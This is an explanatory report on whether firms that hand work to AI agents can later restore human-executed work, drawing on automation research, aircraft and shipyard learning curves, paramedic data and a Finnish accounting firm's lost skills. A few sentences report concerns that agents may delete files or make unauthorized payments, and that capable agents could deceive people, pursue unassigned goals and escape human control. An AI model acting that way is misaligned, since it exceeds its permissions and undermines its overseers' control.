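# Can Firms Go Back to Human-Executed Work After Reorganizing Around AI Agents?

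## What human execution capacity is and why a firm might need it back

Human execution capacity is an organization's ability to have its own people do a piece of work, to the required standard and volume, without an AI agent acting for them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work itself, using tools and changing records, instead of only answering questions. Firms rarely needed a separate term for this capacity while people did the work, because those people were the capacity. Once an agent takes over, claims still get paid and invoices still go out, but the firm's ability to do either with its own people may be shrinking.

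A return is a move from agent-executed work back to human-executed work, with or without AI advice. Agents are too new for any firm to have returned after relying on them for ten or fifteen years. Much of the evidence on how hard a return would be therefore has to come from older cases: gaps in aircraft and submarine production, an accounting firm that switched off its automation, pilots who rarely fly by hand, and railway maintenance that was contracted out and later brought back in-house.

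### One claim, handled twice

In an insurance department staffed by human handlers, a household claim for a flooded kitchen starts with a handler who takes the call, opens a file, checks that the policy covers escapes of water, and asks for photographs and a plumber's report. The handler then has to decide what happened, because policies commonly cover a pipe that burst but exclude one that dripped for a year. Photographs often don't show which it was, but someone who has seen a few hundred water-damaged kitchens can usually tell, and newer handlers can ask the person at the next desk. The handler then reserves a sum for the likely cost, approves repairs up to a personal limit, gets a manager's signature for anything above it, and writes to the customer. Trainees in the same room handle claims for cracked hobs and stolen bicycles, and a senior colleague checks their files.

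Now the insurer gives the process to an agent. It takes the call, reads the policy, inspects the photographs, sets the reserve, pays most claims outright and passes the unusual ones to a small team. Real insurers are moving in this direction. ALLIE, the AI assistant of the American insurer Allstate, handles millions of service calls (24/7 Wall St., *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls*, 2026). The company also plans a personal agentic assistant for its customers (Hemenway, *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, 2026). The kitchen example goes somewhat further, because its agent settles claims as well as answering calls.

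On the agent's first day, the insurer can still handle claims without it, because the handlers are still there and could take the files back within hours. Two years later, most of them have left. The small team that remains sees only unusual claims and has not priced an ordinary kitchen in months. The policy wording has changed twice, but nobody has updated the handlers' manual. The IT department has withdrawn the handlers' permission to release payments because unused access is a security risk. The form they used when the system was down no longer matches the fields in the database. There are no trainees because the agent now handles the simple claims they would practise on, such as stolen bicycles.

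### What has gone missing

The most obvious loss is staff. Suppose the department once had 40 handlers who each closed six claims a day, and now has six people who handle exceptions. If the agent stops and 240 claims still arrive each day, those six can close 36 at the old pace, so the backlog grows by 204 a day. Even if AI advice doubled their speed, the backlog would grow by 168 a day.

The six may also be out of practice. Skill decay is the loss of a person's ability to do a task through lack of practice. Here it stays hidden because the agent prices the ordinary kitchens, so no handler makes a mistake that would reveal it. Skill loss that nobody notices until the automation stops is called latent skill loss.

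Process knowledge is knowledge of which steps a piece of work needs, in what order, with which exceptions and why, and much of it was never written down. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026), experts say that companies often document procedures such as bookkeeping and data processing poorly. One of them, Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester, added that employers overlook work outside the formal job description, such as sensing moods or calling an impromptu meeting. Documentation can fall further behind once an agent does the work. When the insurer changes its policy wording, it updates the agent's instructions but not the manual for people. Even a handler who remembered the old process perfectly would then settle claims by rules that are two years out of date.

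All of this falls under organizational forgetting, the decline over time in an organization's working experience through staff turnover, skill decay and lapsed routines. The parts are still worth separating because they need different repairs. Hiring restores numbers, but new recruits don't know this insurer's exceptions, and even a perfect manual is not much use to a department with only six people.

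Handlers also need system permission to release payments and a form they can use when the software fails. Both take little effort to keep and are probably quick to restore, provided someone remembers them before they are needed. Training posts are harder to keep and restore. Trainees learned to judge harder claims, such as those for kitchens, by handling simple ones, such as those for stolen bicycles. An insurer that gives the simple claims to an AI agent stops training people to judge the harder ones, and it may not notice until its current handlers retire.

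### What AI advice changes

In human-executed, AI-advised work, AI supplies analysis or recommendations, and people decide and take every action. In the kitchen claim, the system might read the plumber's report, point out the exclusion for slow leaks, estimate a 70 percent chance that the leak was slow, and draft a letter. The handler then decides whether to pay, enters the payment and sends the letter. An agent would do all of this itself, perhaps with a person pressing an approval button. Without AI, the handler would have to find the exclusion and judge the odds alone.

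So returning to AI-advised work should be easier than returning to unaided work, but how much easier depends on what the firm has lost. Advice makes each handler faster, and it can replace a fair amount of process knowledge if the firm has kept the agent's rules in human-readable form. It helps much less when handlers can no longer tell that the advice is wrong. If they accept every recommendation, the result is close to agent-executed work, but slower.

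### Why a firm might want to go back

The obvious reason a firm might need human execution capacity back is that its agent fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists hazards that include agents silently deleting files, making unauthorized payments and making private data public. In most cases, the firm will repair the agent or switch to a different one. A return to human-executed work becomes likely when the repair is slow, or when the firm no longer trusts any agent with the task.

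A supplier can also withdraw the system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists the end of a vendor's contract as one trigger for taking an AI system out of service, along with operational failures, bias incidents and regulatory action. The firm would normally turn first to another supplier's agent, but switching may take time. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that dependence on a model provider can be deeper than dependence on a cloud host, because workflows, tuning and surrounding tools are all built around one provider's system. People would have to do the work until the new agent was ready.

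A firm may also need human capacity back because of regulators, courts or parliaments. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, as Frimpong recounts. The system scored applications and was not an agent, but it shows how a tool can become untenable after years of routine use. The law can also require some human capacity while the AI is still in use. The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers who can override or disregard a high-risk system's output, as Mitchell and colleagues note. That is hard to do well without knowing how to make the decision oneself.

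Finally, a firm or a government might decide that AI should advise but not act. The most developed case for such systems is probably the "Scientist AI" proposal of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that highly capable agents could deceive people, pursue goals nobody gave them and escape human control, and they propose building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Their design combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities attached. They suggest using it to help human scientists, to support research on safer advanced AI, and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm is too high. Only some of these uses imply a return to human execution. An insurer that used such a system as an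 adviser would need people to settle claims, but one that used it as a guardrail could keep its agent.

How much warning a firm gets depends on why it needs people to do the work again. It gets none when an agent breaks, and if a supplier exits, the firm may lose the AI's advice along with the agent. A firm that chooses to switch to advisory AI can run both arrangements side by side for as long as it likes, and can hire and train people first. Human capacity that is adequate for this planned change could be useless in an emergency.

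### Bainbridge's argument

People worried about this kind of loss long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, made the argument that most later writers build on. The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may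 have become an inexperienced operator again, yet taking over demands more skill than usual because something is already wrong.

The same goes for knowledge. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so they mostly forget classroom teaching if they don't practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The first years after automation may therefore look better than later ones, for example at an insurer whose exceptions team still consists of people who used to handle claims.

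Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them simulator time. She writes that operators at one automated plant switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Better automation may not solve the problem, because the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

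Bainbridge also argued that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking, and react more slowly and less coherently than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves. If that holds for office work, a return to AI-advised work would put people back in charge of each action but might not rebuild their judgement.

The paper's argument draws on other people's studies of operators and of attention, and it includes no estimate of how fast skill declines. Part of it transfers poorly to office work, because a plant operator may have seconds or minutes to act and needs a feel for the current state of the process, while a claim for a flooded kitchen can wait until tomorrow. The office case is worse in another respect, since Bainbridge's operators were still in the control room but many of the insurer's handlers have gone.

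### The argument applied to agents

The three 2026 papers already mentioned extend this reasoning to current AI. None reports a new experiment or data set, so the strength of their claims depends on their arguments and the studies they cite.

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with people's ability to oversee agents. They point out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorize, often faster than anyone can follow. People tire of the requests and approve them without much attention, and over time they lose the knowledge they would need to object. They cite studies of over-reliance on AI, interviews and self-reports from software developers, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Concluding that a firm could no longer do the work itself goes a step further, since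 checking a claim and settling one are different tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also give good reasons why overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but these don't establish that people will fail to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their remedies include regularly doing the task without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's.

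Frimpong uses the word "debris" for what remains in an organization after it withdraws an AI system. Two of the six kinds matter most here. Capability debris is lost judgement and know-how, and the test for it is whether staff could competently do the old task today without the system. Procedural debris is a workflow that still relies on the system's outputs. A firm could have one without the other. For example, its staff may still be skilled, but the process may include a step that only the agent could perform. The distinction is useful, but Frimpong's cases provide little evidence about lost skills. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women's résumés, and Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch case is far better documented, but Frimpong discusses the harm to families, the political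 fallout and the slow compensation, not whether officials could still assess applications unaided.

Rohde explains why managers might let human capacity go without meaning to. AI output looks like the work of a skilled department, so managers infer that they have replaced the skill and hire less. They see the savings within the quarter, but the shortage of experts appears years later, when it is hard to trace to any one decision. Rohde calls the accumulated shortfall "capability debt" and emphasizes junior posts, where future experts learn. The closest thing to direct evidence is an analogy with US federal agencies, which still run critical systems in old languages such as COBOL and struggle to find people who can maintain them. Rohde also cites evidence that AI helps well-run teams whose members still review the work, so the claim applies to replacing people rather than to every use of AI.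 Some of the supporting material concerns weaknesses in 2025 coding tools that newer models have largely overcome. The argument about junior posts still holds, and may even be stronger, because better agents leave less for beginners to do.

### How far firms have gone

The most widely quoted figures on AI-related job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 142,393 of those, about a fifth, to AI. The monthly AI-attributed totals vary widely. AI accounted for a record 38,579 cuts in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger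 Report* (2026) for that month, and for 20,992 in November, more than sixteen times October's figure.

The cuts are spreading beyond technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said insurers and consumer-goods makers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans for how work gets done, as quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

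It is much less certain that AI caused these cuts. Employers gave the reasons themselves, and Rohde notes that firms can gain with investors by presenting AI as a substitute for labor. Bussewitz reports that some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, which is different from an agent taking over the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) found that labor data did not support the employers' explanation. The count covers announcements, and CME Group (2026) urges caution because the count does not separate cuts by when they will happen. According to 中财网, several studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, though large companies that adopt it tend to cut more, and early-career staff are the most affected.

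The number of announced job cuts is only a rough guide to how much human execution capacity firms have lost. An insurer can lose its claims handlers through retirement and a hiring freeze without announcing any cuts, while another can cut a fifth of its staff and still have enough practised people to do the work by hand. Some firms have already rehired for jobs they said they cut because of AI, but nobody knows how many, partly because companies don't always publicize the reversal, as Bussewitz reports.

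## Aircraft and ship production: measuring how fast organizations forget

Factory records measure lost capacity more closely than counts of job cuts do. An aircraft maker logs the hours of labor that go into each aircraft, so when it cuts production for a few years and then raises it again, researchers can see from the logs how much efficiency it lost in between. Since about 1990, economists have used records like these to estimate how fast organizations forget. Their estimates range from no forgetting at all to the loss of nearly everything within a year.

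### Lockheed's L-1011

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984. The TriStar competed with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in a volatile market, and Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses Lockheed's own count of the direct labor hours in each aircraft. This includes making parts, assembly and flight testing, but not the wings, doors and other large pieces that subcontractors made.

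Hours per aircraft fell steeply and then more gradually over the first 112 aircraft, in the usual pattern of learning. Number 112, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Hours then rose to a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, even though the company had far more practice by then and was building a similar aircraft in the same plants.

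Benkard thinks Lockheed lost experience when orders fell. An aircraft maker lays off workers in a slump, often can't get the same people back, and has to train new ones. Lockheed's union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim a better job when one opened up, and could displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single vacancy might move as many as ten people into new jobs. When Lockheed raised output, it therefore brought in novices and also moved experienced workers into jobs they had not done before. A company can lose experience this way even if no worker forgets anything. Benkard thinks individuals may well have forgotten too, because a worker could spend up to four weeks on one assembly before starting the next.

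### The learning curve and the forgetting equation

A learning curve relates the labor needed for one unit of output to the experience of the firm that makes it. In its usual form,

$$L = A \times E^{\theta}$$

Here $L$ is the labor the next aircraft needs, $A$ is the labor the first one needed, $E$ is the firm's experience, and $\theta$ is a negative number that sets how fast labor falls. Each doubling of experience multiplies labor by $2^{\theta}$. If $\theta$ is −0.32, labor falls by 20 percent per doubling, the rate engineers took from T. P. Wright's 1936 paper on airframe costs.

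Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call this pattern a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Wright's caution was sensible, because costs can fall for reasons other than experience. The Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War, are a standard example of learning. Yet Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the estimated rate of learning changed once the analysis included the yards' investment in equipment, and that some of the gain in productivity came from a decline in quality. Economists measure forgetting against the learning curve, so any error in estimating learning carries over to estimates of forgetting.

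In the traditional version, $E$ is simply the number of units built so far, so it can only go up. An aircraft from 1970 counts for as much as one from last month. Benkard found that this version fitted the first 112 aircraft well, with labor falling by 30 percent per doubling, but it could not account for the later rise. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), who studied wartime shipyards, had proposed an equation in which experience also drains away, and Benkard applied it to Lockheed:

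$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

$E_t$ is the firm's experience this month, measured in aircraft, and $E_{t-1}$ is its experience last month. The retention rate, $\delta$, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The last term, $q_{t-1}$, is the number of aircraft the firm finished last month, each of which adds one unit of experience. Suppose a firm has experience worth 100 aircraft, keeps 96 percent of it each month and finished 3 aircraft last month. Its experience is now 96 + 3 = 99. It would have to finish four aircraft a month to keep its experience at 100, and Lockheed averaged only three and a half a month in its best year. If $\delta$ is 1, the firm loses no experience and the equation reduces to the traditional version.

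Benkard estimated $\delta$ at 0.96, with a standard error of 0.003. At that rate, 61 percent of the original experience remains after 12 months and half remains after about 17. Allowing for forgetting cut the traditional curve's squared error by more than three-quarters, and the new curve followed both the fall in hours and the later rise. The estimated learning rate also rose, to between 35 and 40 percent per doubling, because a firm that keeps losing experience must learn quickly for its hours to fall as fast as Lockheed's did.

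With these two numbers it is possible to work out what a stop would cost. After a year without production, experience is 0.613 of what it was. If labor falls by 35 percent per doubling, $\theta$ is −0.621, and 0.613 raised to that power is 1.36, so the next aircraft needs 36 percent more labor than before the stop. If labor falls by 40 percent per doubling, $\theta$ is −0.737 and the increase is 43 percent. The same calculation for other lengths of stop gives:

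| Length of stop | Experience left | Labor per aircraft (before the stop = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 1.08 to 1.09 |
| 6 months | 78% | 1.16 to 1.20 |
| 1 year | 61% | 1.36 to 1.43 |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.84 to 2.06 |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.6 to 6.1 |

The five-year figure amounts to nearly starting over, since Lockheed's first aircraft took about six times the labor of its best one. It is also the least reliable figure. Lockheed built at least four aircraft even in its slowest year, so its data can't show whether experience would keep fading at the same rate through several years without any production.

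Recovery is also slow, because in this model a firm regains experience only by building. If a firm builds at a steady rate for many years, stops for one year and then resumes at the old rate, its experience is at 76 percent of the old level twelve months after the restart. Each aircraft then still needs 18 to 22 percent more labor than before the stop.

A firm can lose experience without stopping production. At a constant rate of output, experience levels off when the monthly loss equals the monthly addition, which for a $\delta$ of 0.96 is 25 months' worth of production. A firm that permanently halves its output therefore ends up with half the experience and needs 54 to 67 percent more labor per aircraft. Conversely, in one of Benkard's simulations, building a single model at 40 a year instead of 20 cut the average labor per aircraft from about 374,000 hours to 325,000.

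Benkard treats $\delta$ as a summary of several things that the data can't separate, including turnover, layoffs and plain forgetting. The firm may also have some control over $\delta$. For instance, a manufacturer might keep underused workers through a slump, or arrange to rehire workers it laid off.

### Forgetting or missing parts?

Two of the more obvious explanations for Lockheed's rising hours, a strike and idle workers kept on the payroll, don't hold up. The machinists went on strike for the last three months of 1977, but output was already low, the strike coincided with only the start of the rise, and the second peak came more than two years after the strike ended. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest, but the peak came when output was high again.

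A new version of the aircraft explains part of the rise. The L-1011-500, which Lockheed began building in 1978, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo and galley layout. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience with older versions carried over to it, so the first one needed about 25 percent more labor than an older version would have. Without this adjustment, the estimate of $\delta$ was 0.952, which leaves 55 percent of experience after a year instead of 61 percent. The new version and forgetting raised hours at about the same time, and the simpler model attributed both effects to forgetting.

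Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that omitting other factors exaggerates the estimate much more. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what else could disrupt production. Their model, which Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, includes parts shortages, strikes and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline that needs a spare part may ask the manufacturer to take one from an unfinished plane. With these factors included, the model closely tracked the MD-80's actual costs, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output. The economists concluded that they did not need organizational forgetting to explain that rise.

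They then applied the model to the L-1011 and again found a much smaller role for forgetting. They had no Lockheed data on parts shortages, so they used a proxy. The MD-80 result is more convincing because the Lockheed result depends on how well the proxy tracks actual shortages. Parts shortages also may not always be a separate explanation from forgetting. If a supplier delivers late because it laid off experienced workers during the slump, the shortage is partly a result of forgetting at another firm.

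Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to their usual level. *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?* (Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski, 2002), an earlier study of a commercial aircraft maker, likewise found that production returned to its earlier level within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns. Benkard's estimates imply that a three-month stop would raise labor per aircraft by only 8 or 9 percent, which is compatible with the slight rise in costs but harder to reconcile with the quick recovery.

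But a strike is a poor test of what happens after layoffs. Strikers generally return to their jobs. In the meantime, according to Clement, supervisors and managers replace them on the line and keep their own knowledge fresh. A firm that has laid off most of the people who did the work has neither advantage.

### Wartime shipyards

Estimates of forgetting in the wartime shipyards started very high and have come down in much the same way. According to Benkard, the two studies that preceded the L-1011 paper, including the shipyard study by Argote, Beckman and Epple, estimated monthly retention at between 0.75 and 0.85. That would leave only 5 to 15 percent of a yard's experience after a year.

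Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero." The new data made it possible to control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine how forgetting was related to labor turnover. The mix of ships matters because, as with the L-1011-500, a yard that switches to an unfamiliar design probably needs more hours for a while, and an economist who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting.

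Later writers disagree about Thompson's estimate. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, put it at 35 percent of experience surviving after a year. kingcnut's blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a monthly loss of 3 to 6 percent, which would leave 48 to 69 percent after a year. Thompson's own summary is a better guide than either, and it leaves open the possibility that the yards forgot nothing.

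Estimates of forgetting tend to shrink as the data improve. The early shipyard figures are probably much too high. Benkard's 4 percent a month may be somewhat high too, although it comes from unusually detailed data and held up against many alternatives. The low estimates come from yards and plants that were still producing, so they don't show that a firm could cheaply restart a kind of work after stopping it for years and dispersing the people who did it.

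### Staff turnover and skill decay

A firm that wants to slow forgetting needs to know whether it is losing experience because staff leave or because those who stay forget. Better pay might help with the first problem and regular practice with the second. Company-level data can't separate the two, so David and Brachet used records that identified individual ambulance paramedics in Mississippi.

David and Brachet looked at trauma calls, such as car crashes, falls and assaults. They built each paramedic's work history from about 613,000 runs between 1991 and 2005, and measured performance on the runs from 2001 to 2005. They measured it by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send whichever crew is near and available, so experienced paramedics should not get systematically easier or harder cases, and David and Brachet found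 that experience had little connection with the type of patient or scene. They also controlled for injuries, procedures, location and time of day. As a check, they repeated the individual-level analysis for the time between the emergency call and the crew's alert, which paramedics can't influence, and found no sign of learning or forgetting.

Their model divides a company's experience into that of people who stayed, people who left and new recruits. From one quarter to the next, companies kept about 77 percent of the experience of those who stayed, but only 37 percent of the experience of those who had left. Skill decay therefore accounts for a loss of 23 percentage points, and departure for another 40. If a novice replaces the average paramedic, turnover accounts for about 62 percent of the total loss. This split is uncertain because the 37 percent figure has a fairly wide margin of error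 and the estimated value of new recruits' experience varied a lot with the choice of controls.

Ambulance companies kept only about a quarter of their experience from one year to the next, far less than Lockheed did, but the loss did much less harm because experience made paramedics only slightly faster. By the individual-level estimates, a paramedic whose accumulated experience shrank to a quarter would take about 5 percent longer, or roughly two minutes on an average run. With the same loss, Lockheed would have needed more than twice the labor per aircraft. Estimating how much performance a firm would lose by returning to human-executed work therefore requires knowing both the retention rate and how much experience improves performance at the task.

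Separately, each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma call added about a second to the next one. Practice at related work didn't seem to help, since paramedics who had handled more medical emergencies, such as strokes and cardiac arrests, were no faster on trauma calls. This is a reason to doubt that an insurer's few remaining claims handlers would stay in practice for ordinary claims by handling only unusual ones.

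The study also casts some doubt on earlier attempts to account for turnover. Economists without individual records had used rates of hiring and departure instead. When David and Brachet tried this, the rates captured little of the loss, probably because a company that loses a veteran and one that loses a recent recruit can have the same turnover rate. They suggest that earlier studies may therefore have understated the effect of turnover. A firm that tracks only how many people have left also can't tell how much experience left with them.

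The evidence on other services is thinner. David and Brachet cite an estimate by Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) that pizza franchises keep only 5 percent of their experience after a year, with high staff turnover the suspected cause. Benkard noted that forgetting had at the time been documented only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which were labor-intensive, had fairly high turnover and relied on learning by individual workers. Nobody had tested whether these features cause forgetting. The office work that firms hand to AI agents is often labor-intensive and reliant on individual learning too. But a pizza shop with constant turnover is a poor guide to an accounts department where people stay for ten years, and there are too few estimates from services to give a typical rate of forgetting for office work.

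### Whether know-how sits in workers or in the plant

The ambulance companies lost most of what their departing staff knew. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) describes a car plant where much more of the know-how seems to have belonged to the plant itself rather than to individual workers. The study uses production records for nearly 200,000 cars from a single model year, which began just after the company had redesigned the car, changed the layout of the assembly line and organized the workers into teams. Defects per car fell from about 70 at the start to about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the end of the year.

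Seven weeks into production, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent only a week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift's defect rate was slightly below the first shift's from the beginning, and on average it stayed 5 to 10 percent lower. If the know-how had been mainly in workers' heads, the second shift should have started with a high defect rate, as the first shift had. Workstations that produced many defects during the day also tended to produce many at night, when different people were working at them.

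Keeping absences at the level of the plant's better periods would have cut defects by only about 1 percent. Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning had gone into the plant itself, perhaps through adjusted tools and redesigned workstations, or into the way the company organized the work.

The plant introduced two new versions of the car during the year, and each started with a high defect rate even though the workers and equipment were already in place. Defects on the original version rose by almost 30 percent when the second new version arrived. This fits what happened when Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500. Know-how that passes easily to new people doing the same job can still transfer poorly to a slightly different product. A firm may therefore have trouble going back to human work if its products or rules have changed a lot while agents were doing the job, even if it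 has kept good records of the old process.

Levitt and colleagues also estimated that the plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its experience a week. Without new production, only 3 to 20 percent would remain after a 45-week model year. Such rapid loss seems hard to reconcile with know-how that is built into the plant. The estimate probably deserves little weight, because allowing for forgetting barely improved the model's fit and a simple time trend did almost as well.

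The evidence that know-how is held in the plant is stronger, but it has limits. Absences are much less disruptive than permanently losing most of the workforce, because absent workers usually come back and, on a line organized into teams, colleagues can cover for them. The second shift also joined a plant that was already running, with experienced people to watch. In an office, the nearest equivalents of adjusted tools and well-designed workstations are probably forms, screens, checklists and access rights, which the insurer in the kitchen example allowed to lapse. A firm that kept all of them might be able to train new staff fairly quickly, but those staff would have no experienced workers to watch.

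## An accounting firm that switched off its automation after seven years

In 2015, an accounting firm in Finland removed software that had done a difficult part of its work for seven years. Its accountants then found they could no longer do that part properly by hand. The case shows how office workers can lose a skill while the work keeps getting done, and what it took to get the skill back. It can't show how fast the skill faded, because the firm kept no labor records like Lockheed's.

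*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the case and calls the firm AccComp to protect its identity. A shorter, earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), says AccComp used the software for over a decade, while the later one gives the dates as 2008 to 2015. The later paper draws on more interviews, so seven years is probably right.

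Firms rarely let outsiders study a failure like this. The researchers heard of this one when someone at AccComp mentioned the removal in passing, Penttinen told Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*.

### What the software took over

AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of buildings and machinery. Each year, these clients record depreciation, which means writing off part of the cost of these fixed assets. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount it claims on its tax return.

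Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In the first year the client writes off €10,000 in its accounts but claims only €4,000 for tax, leaving the other €6,000 for later. The machine is now worth €90,000 in the accounts and €96,000 in the tax records. Someone has to track that gap until it closes, and do the same for every other asset. If nobody does, the differences build up over several years and become hard to trace.

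The law and the tax office offer little practical guidance on this, so accountants mostly learn by doing. Mistakes can be serious because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare.

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand. The firm then bought a specialized program, which the 2023 paper calls FAMSyst. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the depreciation, matched the accounts to the tax records and produced a report laid out exactly like the tax office's form. The report also answered questions the tax office was likely to ask about unusual items. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed.

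The program followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning (Rinta-Kahila, 2024, *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*). It was still closer to an AI agent than to an adviser, because it did the calculations and filled in the forms itself. People entered the data and sent off the result.

### Why the accountants stopped checking

The program made so few mistakes that the tax office, which had often queried AccComp's reports, almost stopped doing so. Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm (all names are pseudonyms), saw no danger in relying on the program because it worked.

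Over time, the accountants stopped following what the program did with their data and stopped keeping up with tax law. Amy, another accountant, often paid no attention during internal training because she knew the program would handle any changes. The accountants sent reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked a question, their colleague Mary copied the program's suggested answer into the reply.

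AccComp had taken some precautions. It had appointed one accountant as the "key user," who attended outside courses and passed the material on to the others. It encouraged the other accountants to attend but didn't require it, and it never tested their skills. The program also had a help function that showed the logic behind each step, but the accountants rarely opened it.

Amy and Mary joined the department at about the time the program arrived, and although they could handle standard cases, they never learned the finer points. The latent skill loss at AccComp therefore included both experienced people losing skills and newer people never learning them. Tax law also kept changing, so even an accountant who forgot nothing would have fallen behind. None of this showed in the results, because the reports were correct whether or not the person sending them understood them.

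### The missing step

In 2015, AccComp's senior managers decided to put all the firm's accounting on one IT system. The new system replaced both the main accounting software and FAMSyst, but had no functions specific to fixed assets. The managers did not fully realize how much FAMSyst did. The accountants asked for certain features to be carried over, but they couldn't give a complete list because they didn't know everything the program did either. One accountant recalled that the planners had left out the function that allocated depreciation differences to a client's assets, which they took to be a "luxury feature."

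The accountants now had to manage depreciation in Excel. The key user, who was unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards, and the firm lost most of its remaining expertise as a result.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences since the switch. Amy explained that the accountants hadn't known the program did this, or that it needed doing. Reports of how long the error lasted differ slightly. According to the 2018 paper, the allocations were missing for two years, but one accountant remembered noticing only after a year.

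This loss is worse than forgetting how to do a step, because an accountant who has never heard of allocating depreciation has no reason to look it up or ask for help. AccComp's accountants produced balance sheets that looked finished but were wrong, and the firm learned of the errors from other people.

AccComp chose when to make the change, so it had advance warning that a firm doesn't get when its system breaks, but this did little good because the firm didn't know what it had lost. If the accountants had prepared one set of reports by hand while the old program was still running, the two sets would have differed, and the accountants would probably have noticed the missing step before any client did.

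### Relearning the work

AccComp first called in consultants from the program's maker. They traced the depreciation differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. By then a client had asked how it could trust the firm's figures. Donna, another accountant, said AccComp would have faced sanctions if the errors had remained.

The accountants pleaded for the new system to do the work automatically, as the old one had. The managers were unmoved because they thought the accountants should have the skill themselves. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, had asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report.

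So the accountants had to relearn the work. They could still open old client files in an offline version of FAMSyst, so they extracted Excel forms from it and worked backwards to find out how it had calculated its figures. This was enough for fairly simple cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp held workshops on example cases and sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals so that the firm would not have to work everything out again. The firm kept buying help from the program's maker for the hardest cases.

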